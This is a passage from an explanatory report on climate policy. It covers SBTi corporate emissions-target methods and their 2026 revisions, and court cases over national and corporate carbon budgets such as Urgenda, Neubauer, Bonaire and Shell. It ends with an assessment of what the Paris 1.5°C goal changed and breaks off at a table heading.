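The other main method tries to allow for this. Krabbe and colleagues (2015), in *Aligning corporate greenhouse-gas emissions targets with climate goals*, divided a global budget among sectors, using a scenario from the International Energy Agency, and then had the companies in each sector converge on the same emissions per unit of output by 2050. The target for a company in year y is

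CI(y) = d × p(y) × m(y) + SI(2050)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CI(y) | The company's target intensity, such as tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel |
| SI(2050) | The intensity the whole sector should reach in 2050 |
| d | The company's base-year intensity minus SI(2050), or how far it has to go |
| p(y) | The share of the sector's own journey still ahead: (SI(y) − SI(2050)) ÷ (SI(base) − SI(2050)) |
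| m(y) | The company's base-year market share divided by its share in year y |

Take a steelmaker that produces 10 million tonnes of steel a year and emits 2.1 tonnes of CO2 for each. Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that the sector averages 1.8 tonnes in the base year and should reach 1.3 in 2030 and 0.3 in 2050. Then d is 1.8 and p is 1.0 ÷ 1.5, or two-thirds. If the company's market share stays the same, m is 1 and the target for 2030 is

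1.8 × ⅔ × 1 + 0.3 = 1.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel

Its emissions would fall from 21 million tonnes to 15 million. If the company instead grows to 12 million tonnes of steel while the sector's total output stays the same, m falls to 10 ÷ 12, the target tightens to 1.3, and emissions are 15.6 million tonnes. The extra two million tonnes of steel raise the company's permitted emissions by only 0.6 million tonnes of CO2, or 0.3 tonnes per tonne of steel, which is the intensity planned for 2050.

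If every company in the sector uses the formula and output develops as forecast, their targets add up exactly to the sector's budget, because companies that gain market share are allowed few extra emissions for it and those that lose share get a looser target. A new steelworks can push the sector over budget, because the formula gives existing companies all but 0.3 tonnes of emissions for each tonne of steel the new plant makes. The sector stays within its budget only if the new plant starts out emitting as little per tonne of steel as the industry is supposed to in 2050.

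### From one firm back to the world

Absolute contraction has the same problem with new companies, which have no base year to cut from. Bjørn, Lloyd and Matthews (2021) compared seven methods of setting company targets and found that the targets may not add up to the global path they came from, and that the size of the mismatch depends on the method and on how companies grow.

The base year matters too. Until April 2026, a company whose base year was later than 2020 had to make steeper annual cuts to catch up. An appendix by SBTi (2026) gives the required rates as 8.4 per cent a year from a 2025 base and 10.5 per cent from a 2026 base. Each rate is 42 per cent divided by the number of years left until 2030. These rates were becoming impossible to meet, and Trellis' *After SBTi reset, some wonder if targets are still science-aligned* (2026) reports that the need for such steep cuts had led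 some companies to reject the process.

The new rule spreads the effort to 2050. To cut its direct emissions by 90 per cent between 2025 and 2050, a company would need reductions of 3.6 per cent a year, which the rule raises to the old minimum of 4.2 per cent. The table applies the rules to a company that emits one million tonnes a year, all from its own fuel. In the last two rows, the company makes no cuts until 2025.

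| Base year and rule | Yearly cut (tonnes) | Emissions in 2030 (tonnes) | Total, 2021–2030 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 42,000 | 580,000 | 7.7 |
| 2025, old rule | 84,000 | 580,000 | 8.7 |
| 2025, new rule | 42,000 | 790,000 | 9.4 |

Under the new rule, the late starter emits about 22 per cent more over the decade than the company that began in 2020, and both have a valid target. SBTi (2026) says the change keeps targets in line with net zero by 2050 and that companies whose emissions have risen must compensate. The equations require this of a company that keeps its old base year. If its emissions had grown to 1.2 million tonnes by 2025, it would still have to reach 580,000 tonnes in 2030. With 2025 as its base year, it would need to reach only 948,000 tonnes.

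The initiative also tried to limit the extra emissions by assuming that purchased electricity becomes carbon-free by 2040. A company with half its emissions in scope 2 must therefore cut 5.13 per cent a year from a 2025 base, which is faster than the minimum but much slower than the old rate of 8.4 per cent.

In 2025 the initiative proposed a stricter remedy, "budget-conserving contraction", which would have adjusted a company's target to its past emissions so that its total allowance stayed the same. SBTi's *Basis for Conclusions Report* (2026) explains why it dropped the idea. Only 31 per cent of those consulted preferred it, against 47 per cent for a straight line, and many found it too complex or lacked the historical data. The initiative's analysis also found that the two methods gave similar targets when the base year was recent. A recent base year leaves little history to correct for,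 but the excess emissions from before it remain in the atmosphere.

### Suppliers, customers and certificates

Scope 3 is often the largest part of a company's emissions and the part it knows least about. A car maker has to estimate the emissions of steelworks it has never dealt with and of drivers who will own its cars for 15 years. The steelworks also counts the same CO2 under its own scope 1, so adding up company targets doesn't give their combined effect.

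The older rules required near-term targets to cover 67 per cent of scope 3 emissions. The initiative came to see this threshold as arbitrary and thought it encouraged companies to pick the emissions that were easiest to cut. Its new standard covers every category that makes up at least 5 per cent of the total, with exceptions where a company has little influence. A company may also set a target for the share of its suppliers that are "in transition". In *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026), Hans and Mooldijk of the NewClimate Institute, a German research group, write that they know of little evidence that such targets work.

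Companies can report their emissions from electricity in two ways. One uses the average emissions of the local grid. The other uses contracts, including renewable energy certificates, each of which stands for one megawatt-hour of renewable generation. A company that buys enough certificates can report zero emissions from electricity while drawing the same power from the same grid. If the renewable generation would have happened anyway, buying the certificates does not reduce emissions.

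Bjørn and colleagues (2022), in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, examined 115 companies with validated targets. Between 2015 and 2019 these companies reported that their combined scope 2 emissions had fallen by about 31 per cent. Without renewable energy certificates, the fall was about 10 per cent, too slow for 1.5°C and barely enough for "well below 2°C". If the trend continued, 42 per cent of the scope 2 cuts they had promised would not be real. This estimate rests on the assumption that certificates add no new generation. Earlier research supports that assumption for most certificates, but it won't hold for every contract, since some long-term purchase agreements help to finance new plants.

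The initiative has since accepted part of the criticism. Under the new standard, companies calculate their targets from the physical emissions of the grid. To meet them, they must generally buy low-carbon power from plants in the same grid region that are no more than 15 years old. A draft would also have required large users to match their consumption with low-carbon generation hour by hour, starting with half of it in 2030. This would have stopped companies from covering their night-time demand with certificates for midday sun. More than half of those consulted opposed the proposal, saying the tools were lacking or expensive, and some feared it would undermine the purchase agreements that pay for new plants. In the final version, large users only have to report how much of their consumption they match hourly, which Hans and Mooldijk call a missed opportunity.

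### Lapsed commitments and the offsets dispute

Companies used to announce that they would set a target and then had two years to submit one. In March 2024 the initiative marked the commitments of more than 200 companies as removed because they had missed the deadline. Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart lost their net-zero commitments but kept their validated near-term targets. This penalty was mild but public, and the Paris Agreement has no equivalent for governments.

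A month later, on 9 April, the initiative's board announced that companies would be able to use certificates, including carbon credits, against their scope 3 emissions. A carbon credit represents a tonne of emissions that somebody else has avoided or removed, for instance by protecting a forest. The initiative had never let companies count credits towards their targets. Staff protested that the board had bypassed the scientific and technical process, and called for the board members and the chief executive, Luiz Amaral, to resign. Within days the board said that no rule had changed. Amaral announced his departure in July, citing personal reasons, and the initiative then published a review of evidence that was largely unfavourable to credits.

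Both sides had reasonable arguments. Many companies could not see how to meet their scope 3 targets, and credits would have sent money to projects that needed it. But a target that a company can meet by paying for emissions cuts elsewhere no longer describes that company's path to zero, and much research had found that credits overstated the cuts behind them.

The new standard still forbids companies from using offsets to meet a target, but those that have run out of direct options can count some actions outside their own supply chains, such as buying certificates for low-carbon steel made for somebody else. These actions must concern the same kind of activity, and companies have to report them separately from their physical emissions. Forest credits remain excluded, though the distinction between offsetting and what counts toward a target is less sharp than before.

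### The 2026 standard and overshoot

Version 2.0 of the Corporate Net-Zero Standard takes effect in February 2027, and companies can keep using the old version through that year. The new version makes a net-zero target optional instead of required and concentrates on five-year targets. Companies must write a transition plan, and they pursue their targets on a "best-efforts" basis. Hans and Mooldijk welcome much of this but think the many options will make targets hard to compare. They point out that even under the older rules, the fast-fashion company Shein got the same 1.5°C validation as H&M, although their plans differed greatly in quality. Targets that are hard to compare make the standard less useful as a common reference point for companies.

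The standard's stated purpose is to contribute to efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C "by the end of the century", which leaves room for the temperature to go higher first. It has a voluntary programme for the emissions that continue while companies cut, but it does not give them a share of the overshoot to reverse. A company emitting a million tonnes a year across all three scopes could get the lowest level of recognition by paying for 10,000 tonnes of cuts or removals elsewhere each year. To get the highest, a large company with those emissions would have to budget $80 for every tonne, or $80 million a year.

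From 2035, large companies will have to support removals equal to at least 1 per cent of their continuing emissions. For a company with continuing emissions of 1 million tonnes, that is 10,000 tonnes, of which about 1,000 must go into long-lived storage. This is a far smaller share of emissions than the world would have to remove in UNEP's lowest-overshoot scenario. The initiative had considered an earlier date, but 45 per cent of the companies it asked said a 2030 start would put them off or make them less interested.

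A company that misses its target may stay in the scheme if it meets minimum criteria for progress, which the initiative has not yet set, and it must then cut faster. Faster cuts bring it back to the same end point but do not make up for the extra emissions along the way. Suppose a company emitting a million tonnes a year in 2025 plans to fall in a straight line to 100,000 in 2050. If it makes no cuts until 2030 and then falls in a straight line to the same level by 2050, it will have emitted 2.25 million tonnes more than planned. The standard recommends that companies buy removals when they miss a target, but does not require it.

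### Whether participating firms cut more

Watson (2026) reports in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* that 90 per cent of companies with targets see a positive effect on their business, but this figure does not measure their emissions. Even if participants' emissions fell, that would not show that the targets caused the fall, because companies that expect to cut emissions anyway have the most reason to sign up. Energy companies and utilities make up only 3 per cent of those with targets. Companies that extract fossil fuels generally cannot get a target validated, although campaigners have asked a Dutch court to impose a target on Shell.

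The useful comparison is between companies that joined and similar companies that did not, before and after joining. *Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2023), an international study of pledges made through the initiative and CDP, comes fairly close to this. It found that companies making pledges tended to have lower emissions to begin with and reduced them further afterwards, which suggests some effect. But a company may make a pledge just as it decides to close a coal boiler. That decision would then explain both the pledge and the fall in emissions, and statistical controls cannot fully rule this out. Bjørn and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, since a comparison based on reported scope 2 figures may partly measure which companies bought more certificates.

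Companies have also faced little accountability when their targets came due. Jiang and colleagues (2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets due in 2020, whether or not those targets had been validated. They found that 9 per cent had missed their targets and another 31 per cent had stopped mentioning them. The initiative had no standard procedure for assessing whether companies met their targets until version 2.0 introduced one. Validation under that version opens in early 2027, so the first full five-year cycles will end in the early 2030s, after the budget for an even chance of 1.5°C is expected to have run out.

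## Carbon budgets in court

The countries in the Paris Agreement share its temperature goal. If warming passes 1.5°C, the treaty offers no way to tell which of them failed, or by how much. People who sue a government for cutting emissions too slowly therefore have to persuade a judge that one country can owe a duty over a problem that other countries mostly cause. They also have to give the judge a way to measure that duty.

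Governments have often argued in court that their own emissions are too small to matter, an excuse almost every country could use. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2019, saying that "each country is responsible for its part". Courts in Australia, Belgium, Germany and South Korea have also rejected it. *Fair Share Obligations in Climate Change Litigation* (2026), an article on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, traces later "fair share" rulings back to the Dutch court's statement.

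A country's share of the remaining global carbon budget is harder to settle, because a judge must choose a rule for dividing the budget and governments have never agreed on one.

### Rules for dividing the budget

| Rule | Reasoning | Who gets more |
|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | Everyone has the same claim to the atmosphere | Populous countries with low emissions per person |
| Current share ("grandfathering") | Countries keep the share they emit now | Countries with high emissions |
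| Historical responsibility | Past emissions count against a country | Countries that industrialised late |
| Capability | Richer countries can afford to cut more | Poorer countries |

Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2024), reviews these rules and several mixtures of them. It argues that grandfathering and making cuts wherever they are cheapest have no basis in international environmental law and cannot count as fair. The agency prefers equal shares per person, on human rights grounds, but concedes that industrial countries could not keep to such shares even with the greatest effort. Poorer countries would then have to cut more than their fair share for the world to stay within the limit.

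A separate body, the German Advisory Council on the Environment (SRU), has worked out what the per-person rule means for Germany. Its seven professors advise the federal government. *Stellungnahme des Sachverständigenrats für Umweltfragen zu den Verfassungsbeschwerden* (2025), an opinion for the country's Constitutional Court, contains their latest figures. They interpret "well below 2°C" as a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.75°C. They count emissions from 2016, when the Paris Agreement took effect, and use Germany's share of the world population in that year.

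For that limit, Forster and colleagues had estimated a global budget of 473 billion tonnes of CO2 from the start of 2025. Adding the world's emissions from 2016 to 2024 gives the budget as it stood in 2016. Germany gets its share of that total, minus what it has emitted since. With inputs rounded to match the council's results, the sum is

(473 + 370) × 1.1% − 6.8 ≈ 2.5 billion tonnes

If German emissions fell in a straight line, this budget would last until 2033. By the same calculation, Germany has already emitted 1.3 billion tonnes more than its budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C.

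The answer depends heavily on the rule. The first three rows of the table are the council's own results for 1.75°C, and the last two apply its figures to other rules.

| Rule | German budget from 2025 (billion tonnes) | Lasts until, with straight-line cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal per person, counted from 1992 | Below zero | Used up around 2020 |
| Equal per person, counted from 2016 | 2.5 | 2033 |
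| The same, with a share 25% larger | 4.8 | 2040 |
| Equal per person, counted from 2025 | 5.2 | Early 2040s |
| Germany's share of world emissions in 2016–2024 | 8.7 | Early 2050s |

German law requires the country to become climate neutral by 2045. If emissions fell in a straight line until then, their total would far exceed the council's budget but fit easily within the last one.

The council calls its result an upper limit because the method ignores Germany's wealth and its emissions before 2016. The council's best argument for the population rule is that every other country could use it too. If each country chose the rule that suited it best, the national budgets would add up to far more than the global one.

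### Urgenda: a minimum cut

The Dutch case of 2019 avoided this choice. The environmental foundation Urgenda asked for a cut of at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020, while the government was aiming for the EU's target of 20 per cent. A district court ordered the 25 per cent cut in 2015, and the Supreme Court upheld the order. The Supreme Court's summary of the judgment, *Dutch State to reduce greenhouse gas emissions by 25%*, gives two legal grounds, the UN climate convention and the state's duty under the European Convention on Human Rights to protect life and well-being.

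The judges ordered a 25 per cent cut in emissions by 2020, the bottom of the 25 to 40 per cent range that the IPCC had indicated for industrial countries in 2007. The range already reflected some division of effort between rich and poor countries, so the judges did not have to make one. The five extra percentage points came to roughly 11 million tonnes a year, far too little to affect the global temperature measurably.

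Accounts of what followed differ. ESCR-Net's *The State of the Netherlands v. Stichting Urgenda* credits the Netherlands with some of Europe's most ambitious climate policies since 2015, including a decision to close all coal-fired power stations by 2030. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* is more careful. It notes that a new climate law and a national climate agreement were already under way and that the case added pressure. In Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026), two legal scholars write that the state made little effort to carry out the original order. It eventually complied, but with considerable help from the COVID-19 pandemic and low gas prices.

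### Neubauer: a budget that protects future freedom

Germany's Constitutional Court was the first to make a national carbon budget central to its reasoning, in a case named after the activist Luisa Neubauer. The country's 2019 climate act required a 55 per cent cut in emissions by 2030 and set yearly limits until then, with little detail about later years. According to the order of the Federal Constitutional Court (2021), some complainants put Germany's population-based budget at 3.465 billion tonnes from 2020. The judges worked with the advisory council's figure at the time, 6.7 billion tonnes for 1.75°C. The act's limits would have used up nearly all of even this larger budget by 2030.

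The Umweltbundesamt explains that the judges found the council's method coherent and used it to test whether the national targets were plausible, but thought it too uncertain and too dependent on value judgements to yield a fixed number of tonnes. They struck the act down because it left too much of the burden for later, not because it exceeded the budget. The constitution obliges the state to protect the climate, so once the budget was nearly gone the state could justify severe restrictions on anything that emits CO2, such as driving or heating a house. In a translation by the campaign group Germanwatch, the court wrote that "it is precisely this future justifiability that poses the danger". A lenient law in the 2020s therefore already threatened the complainants' freedom in the 2030s, and the legislature had to spread the burden more evenly.

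The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), limits the violation to the Act's lack of detail for the years after 2030. The Ecologic Institute notes in a policy brief that the judges found no breach of the state's duty to protect people from climate change. They also did not hold that 1.5°C was the only permissible limit.

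Parliament revised the act within months, although it had until the end of 2022. It raised the cut for 2030 to 65 per cent and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 it loosened enforcement. Ministries no longer have to correct a missed target in their own sector, and the government must act only when projections show the country exceeding its overall limits two years in a row. According to the SRU, excess emissions from the 2030s will also not count against what Germany may emit after 2040, which defeats the purpose of a budget. New constitutional complaints followed, and the SRU wrote its 2025 opinion for those cases.

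### A duty to state a number

On 9 April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women who argued that heatwaves endangered their health. Switzerland had no national carbon budget and told the court that no established method existed for calculating one. The judges did not accept this as an excuse. They doubted that any climate policy could be effective without some limit on national emissions, "through a carbon budget or otherwise". They held that governments must quantify what they will emit on the way to carbon neutrality and set intermediate targets.

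The judgment requires governments to set a number but gives no rule for calculating it, and according to Verfassungsblog it offers little guidance on whether a particular target is high enough. Governments have little discretion over whether to aim for the necessary cuts and much more over how to make them. Both chambers of the Swiss parliament resisted the judgment, declaring in June 2024 that the country had already done enough, and the government took much the same view that August.

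Later that month, South Korea's Constitutional Court took up a challenge by children and young people to a law that promised a 40 per cent cut from 2018 levels by 2030 and carbon neutrality by 2050, but set no targets for 2031 to 2049. The court ruled unanimously that this omission was unconstitutional, reasoning, like the German judges, that it shifted too much of the burden to the future. It left the 2030 target in place and gave the legislature until the end of February 2026 to fill the gap. In November 2025 the government announced a 2035 target of 53 to 61 per cent below 2018 levels.

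### The International Court of Justice on 1.5°C

A judge calculating a national carbon budget also needs to know which temperature limit to use, and the Paris Agreement names two. On 23 July 2025, in an opinion requested by the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice called 1.5°C the parties' agreed "primary temperature goal". It relied on later UN conference decisions in which governments had resolved to pursue the lower limit. The opinion gave 1.5°C the priority that small island states had been unable to get into the treaty's text.

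The opinion is not binding and does not divide the budget. But the judges held that each country's pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing adequately to the goal. They also held that the ordinary rules on state responsibility for wrongful acts apply to climate harm, which supports Burkett's view that the liability clause adopted in Paris did not rule out every claim for compensation.

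### Bonaire: showing what is left

Six months later, a Dutch court applied both international rulings in a case Greenpeace brought on behalf of the people of Bonaire. The Caribbean island has about 26,000 inhabitants and has been part of the Netherlands since 2010. On 28 January The Hague District Court (2026) ruled that the state had violated the islanders' right to private and family life, and had discriminated against them by protecting them later and less systematically than people in the European Netherlands.

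Greenpeace asked the court to order the state to reach net zero on Dutch territory by 2040, and by 2030 if it could count cuts it paid for abroad. It also asked for a national carbon budget within six months. The judges refused all these requests. In their reading, neither the UN climate treaties nor the KlimaSeniorinnen judgment obliges a state to draw up a carbon budget as such. But a state must show in some way how much it can still emit within the global budget for 1.5°C, and the Netherlands had not done so.

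The judges also used the budget as evidence. In September 2023 the Dutch finance ministry had warned that the country would exceed its remaining budget within two years. Dutch policy assumed emissions per person well above the global average, and the state acknowledged that grandfathering was controversial. The judges asked why the Dutch share was fair and counted the lack of an explanation against the state, but they did not choose an allocation rule.

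The Hague District Court gave the Dutch state 18 months to put binding targets for the whole economy into law, with a path to 2050, and ordered it to disclose its remaining emission allowance. In Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Hague District Court orders the State of the Netherlands to adopt*, Greenpeace's lawyers also stress the ruling's requirement for measures to protect Bonaire by 2030, which they call a first for a European court.

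The judgment is weakest on how strict the targets must be. The judges relied on UN conference decisions that describe a 43 per cent cut in global emissions between 2019 and 2030, and treated this global average as a minimum for rich countries. According to Verfassungsblog, the decisions are not legally binding and the court did not explain how they could bind the Netherlands. The court also saw a "strong indication" that the Dutch aim of 55 per cent below 1990 levels fell short of this minimum. But the emissions that the Dutch count were already about 18 per cent below 1990 levels in 2019, so a further 43 per cent cut would bring them to about 53 per cent below, close to the Dutch aim. The court's stronger points were that the aim was not binding and left out international aviation and shipping.

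The judges described the goal as a maximum of 1.5°C "by the end of this century", a date that is not in the Paris Agreement. That wording allows warming to exceed 1.5°C temporarily, so a Dutch government could not argue that the order lapses when this happens. It could still argue that the limit does not apply until 2100.

The government appealed but had to start complying in the meantime. Six months after the judgment, *Government is not addressing Bonaire climate change ruling* (Quell, 2026) reported that an investigation by the broadcaster NOS had found the government was not complying. It was unclear when the government had to disclose the allowance, because the judges had called six months a reasonable period but put this duty in the same order as the 18-month deadline. In September the climate minister, answering a member of parliament, agreed that the state must obey court orders and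 that the matter was urgent (Van Veldhoven-van der Meer, 2026, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Teunissen*).

On 24 November the appeal court largely refused to suspend the orders. The targets must therefore be law by 28 July 2027 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*). The court exempted international aviation and shipping because Greenpeace had never made a claim about them (Dagblad010, 2026, *Hof*). Ministers informed parliament of the decision in a letter of 4 December (Dutch government, 2026, *Klimaatzaak Bonaire*), and the appeal continues.

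### Britain's statutory budgets

British law requires national caps on emissions, so British judges have not had to divide a global budget. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the government must set a legal cap on greenhouse gas emissions for every five-year period, about 12 years ahead, after taking advice from the independent Climate Change Committee. The act calls these caps carbon budgets, but the committee works them out from the path to the 2050 target and what it thinks Britain can achieve, not as shares of the remaining global budget. The sixth, for 2033 to 2037, is 965 million tonnes, which requires emissions to be about 78 per cent below their 1990 level by 2035.

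Ministers must also prepare policies that will enable them to meet the budgets, and report on those policies to Parliament. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's Net Zero Strategy did not satisfy these duties. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95 per cent of the cuts needed for the sixth budget. They had not told the minister who approved the strategy how much each policy would contribute, and the strategy presented to Parliament omitted the 5 per cent gap.

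The government published a new plan in March 2023, and in May 2024 the High Court found it unlawful too. The minister had assumed that every policy would deliver in full, without enough information about the risk that some would not. The government published a third plan in October 2025.

A court has twice sent a national climate plan back without having to decide what Britain owes the rest of the world. That also limits what such cases can achieve. A claimant could not use these duties to challenge a budget that was far too large if Parliament had approved it, and a later Parliament could repeal the act.

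### Shell and the missing percentage

Deriving a company's emissions limit from the global one takes one more step than deriving a country's. In 2021, in a case brought by Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those of its customers, by 45 per cent between 2019 and 2030. The figure came from global scenarios for 1.5°C. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. The appeal judges still held that Shell must reduce its CO2 emissions, as Milieudefensie (2026) emphasises, but they could not determine by what percentage.

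The judges refused to order Shell to cut emissions from its own operations because the company was already doing what the claimants asked, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. For the much larger emissions of Shell's customers, they considered a global average too general to apply to one company. For example, if Shell sells gas to a factory that used to burn coal, Shell's reported emissions rise even though global emissions fall. The judges also found that experts did not agree on a percentage specific to oil and gas. Companies that set voluntary targets have the same difficulty, but they can choose a method, whereas a court would have to impose one.

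The case is now before the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing on 22 May 2026. Shell argued there that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits on a company, as Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026) reports. The court's advocate general will next issue an advisory opinion. In *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal*, Milieudefensie expects the opinion by the end of 2026 and a ruling in the first half of 2027, while Chambers' legal guide *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) allows for a ruling as late as the third quarter of that year. Milieudefensie began a second case in April 2026 with a demand that does not depend on a percentage, that Shell stop drilling for new oil and gas.

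German claimants tried to assign the carmakers BMW and Mercedes-Benz their own shares of the remaining carbon budget, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the claims in May 2026. The court did not accept that it had a role in imposing duties on companies to cut emissions. Chambers describes the judgments as the first final ones on such duties by a top European civil court.

Claims that don't depend on working out a defendant's share of a carbon budget have recently had more success. In June 2026 a Paris court ordered the oil company TotalEnergies to take account of its customers' emissions, according to Euronews' *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions* (2026). On 13 November Norway's Supreme Court cancelled the production approvals for three oilfields. In *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*, Green (2026) finds both advances and setbacks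 in what that judgment requires of environmental impact assessments.

### Objections and failed cases

Shell's argument about lawmakers is also the main constitutional objection to cases against governments. Cutting emissions affects taxes, jobs and the price of heating, and voters cannot remove judges who get the balance wrong. An American appeals court accepted this objection in 2020 and dismissed *Juliana v. United States*, a case brought by 21 young people. It held that a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions was a matter for Congress and the president.

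The judges in the Bonaire case answered that a court may order the state to reach an objective as long as the court does not dictate the content of a law. They added that they were only holding the state to obligations it had already accepted. This has not satisfied the critics. Verfassungsblog describes efforts in the Dutch parliament to restrict lawsuits by interest groups, and growing doubts about whether governments will obey such court orders. It warns that disobedience could lead to stricter orders, which would then provoke more disobedience.

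Another problem is that a judgment can take years, and estimates of the budget may change in the meantime. The SRU calculated Germany's share from 2025 using both the IPCC's 2021 estimate of the global budget and the newer one by Forster and colleagues. For an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, the German budget was plus 0.6 billion tonnes with the first estimate and minus 1.3 billion with the second. A court order that fixed the number of tonnes in 2021 would soon have been out of date. The German government has cited such uncertainty, the lack of a legal basis and the lack of any agreement on how to divide the global budget as reasons for not using a national one.

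Since Urgenda, courts have mostly required governments to publish and defend their own carbon budgets. This makes the choice of allocation rule visible, but a government could comply by publishing a generous budget with a plausible justification. According to Verfassungsblog, the Bonaire judgment may not give a later court enough guidance to reject such a budget. The SRU's test would help, since a court could ask whether the world would stay within the global budget if every country used the same rule.

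Other cases failed before any judge reached the question of shares. On the day of the KlimaSeniorinnen ruling, the European Court of Human Rights dismissed a case by six young people from Portugal against their own country and 32 others. The applicants had not gone through the Portuguese courts first, and the other 32 states had no jurisdiction over them. The court also dismissed a complaint by the former mayor of a French coastal town because he no longer lived there.

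Courts may soon have to consider what a negative budget means. Wolfgang Lucht, a member of the council, said in Clean Energy Wire's *Germany has used up its "fair share" of CO2 emissions* that Germany can no longer avoid exceeding its population-based share of the 1.5°C budget. The council wants governments to keep counting emissions after their budgets run out, publish the excess and link it to their share of responsibility for the damage. Rich countries that insisted in Paris on ruling out compensation have a reason not to publish such a figure.

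## What the Paris temperature goal changed

Companies, courts and governments use the 1.5°C limit, but this does not prove that the limit has reduced CO2 emissions. Emissions have grown more slowly since the Paris conference of December 2015, and forecasts of warming by 2100 have fallen. But clean energy also became much cheaper over the same years, which might have happened regardless of what governments agreed.

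Net-zero laws are the best evidence that the temperature goal itself changed something, because their target dates come from scenarios for 1.5°C. The evidence from financial markets is weaker because, although investors began to treat carbon-intensive companies differently after the conference, they were reacting to the whole treaty and much else. The slowdown in emissions is clear in the data but has several possible causes. Experts' opinions about what would have happened without the Paris Agreement are the weakest evidence, although they address the question most directly.

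### No world without Paris

Researchers often judge a policy by comparing places that adopted it with places that did not. *International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026) uses a version of this method that relies on countries joining agreements at different times. Such comparisons are hard to make for the Paris Agreement because nearly 200 countries joined at about the same time, leaving few outside it to show what would have happened otherwise.

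That leaves comparisons of the years before and after 2015, which can't separate the effect of Paris from that of anything else that changed in between. They are also a poor test of the 2°C limit, because governments had adopted it in Cancún in 2010. Paris introduced the 1.5°C goal and the national pledges together, in what *Compliance with international commitments* (Maamoun and Kornek, 2026) calls a hybrid system. If governments cut emissions because they had to publish plans and report on them, a treaty without a temperature goal might have worked just as well.

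Nobody can simply subtract the effect of cheaper technology either, because governments helped to make it cheap. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, gives the example of solar power. Bell Labs did early research in the 1950s and the US Department of Energy did more in the 1970s. German and Japanese subsidies brought prices down in the 1990s and 2000s, and Chinese investment has done so since. Much of this happened before the Paris Agreement, so it can't be credited to the treaty. The paper calls the world without such efforts "inherently unknowable".

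*Is the Paris Agreement effective?* (Raiser et al., 2020), an early survey of the research, found mixed evidence and reached no firm verdict either. For instance, the treaty's reporting rules looked like a strength, but the information countries had submitted was often poor and hard to compare.

### Slower growth in emissions

Global greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year from 2016, according to UNEP figures reported by Carbon Brief. They were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, very slightly less than in 2024. This does not mean that they have peaked, since the estimate could be off by 5.5 billion tonnes either way and CO2 emissions from fossil fuels still rose. Land-use emissions fell enough to offset that rise, partly because 2024 had been an exceptional year for wildfires.

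If emissions had kept growing at 1.7 per cent a year over the ten years to 2025, they would have reached about 64 billion tonnes in 2025, and the total for the decade would have been roughly 30 billion tonnes higher. If all of that is counted as CO2, which causes 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, the slowdown has so far prevented a little over 0.01°C of warming, so it matters mainly for what it implies about the rest of the century.

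The old growth rate is also a doubtful guide to what would have happened without Paris. It includes the coal boom of the 2000s, which Hausfather argued in 2019 was not typical of longer-term trends. Growth might have slowed anyway once the boom ended.

For CO2 alone, the slowdown looks sharper. Stone's *'Brakes slammed'* reports an analysis by the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British think tank, which found that emissions rose by 18.4 per cent in the decade to 2015. Since then they have grown by either 0.1 or 0.3 per cent a year, depending on which of the article's two figures is used.

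Many countries differ widely from the global average. According to UNEP's summary, as reprinted by Desdemona Despair, emissions fell over the past decade in 63 countries, by 1.8 billion tonnes in total, and rose in 124, by 7.2 billion. Nearly all of these countries share the same temperature goal, so the goal cannot explain why some cut emissions and others did not. Differences in policy and economic growth are more likely explanations. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have affected emissions, but crediting Paris with those effects would also require evidence that governments adopted the policies because of it.

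### How far the forecasts have fallen

At the Antalya conference in November 2026, the draft cover decision published by the UNFCCC made a much larger claim, that the Paris Agreement "is working". It credited governments with "significant collective progress", from expected warming of more than 4°C "according to some projections" before Paris to about 2.6°C now. Much of that fall comes from the choice of figures. The claim was lost when governments rejected the final pact.

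The 4°C starting point is close to the outcome of RCP8.5, a scenario in which annual CO2 emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Its designers meant it as a worst case, but many people presented it as "business as usual". It stood at about the 90th percentile of scenarios with no further climate policy. Hausfather and colleagues consider the average of these scenarios, which leads to about 3.5°C, much easier to justify as a picture of where the world was heading.

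The 2.6°C at the other end assumes that every country carries out its pledge in full. The starting figure described what would happen without new policies, so the fair comparison is with the policies that governments have today, which lead to about 2.8°C. The claimed fall of 1.4°C then breaks down as follows:

1.4 − 0.5 (a more plausible starting point) − 0.2 (policies instead of pledges) = 0.7°C

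About half of the fall therefore disappears. Other organisations start from similar figures. A UNEP release, reprinted in Tạp chí Môi trường as *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, put the forecasts at the time of Paris at 3°C to 3.5°C. The research group Climate Action Tracker started from 3.6°C in 2015. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) now puts warming under current policies at 2.7°C.

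| Comparison | Then | Now | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
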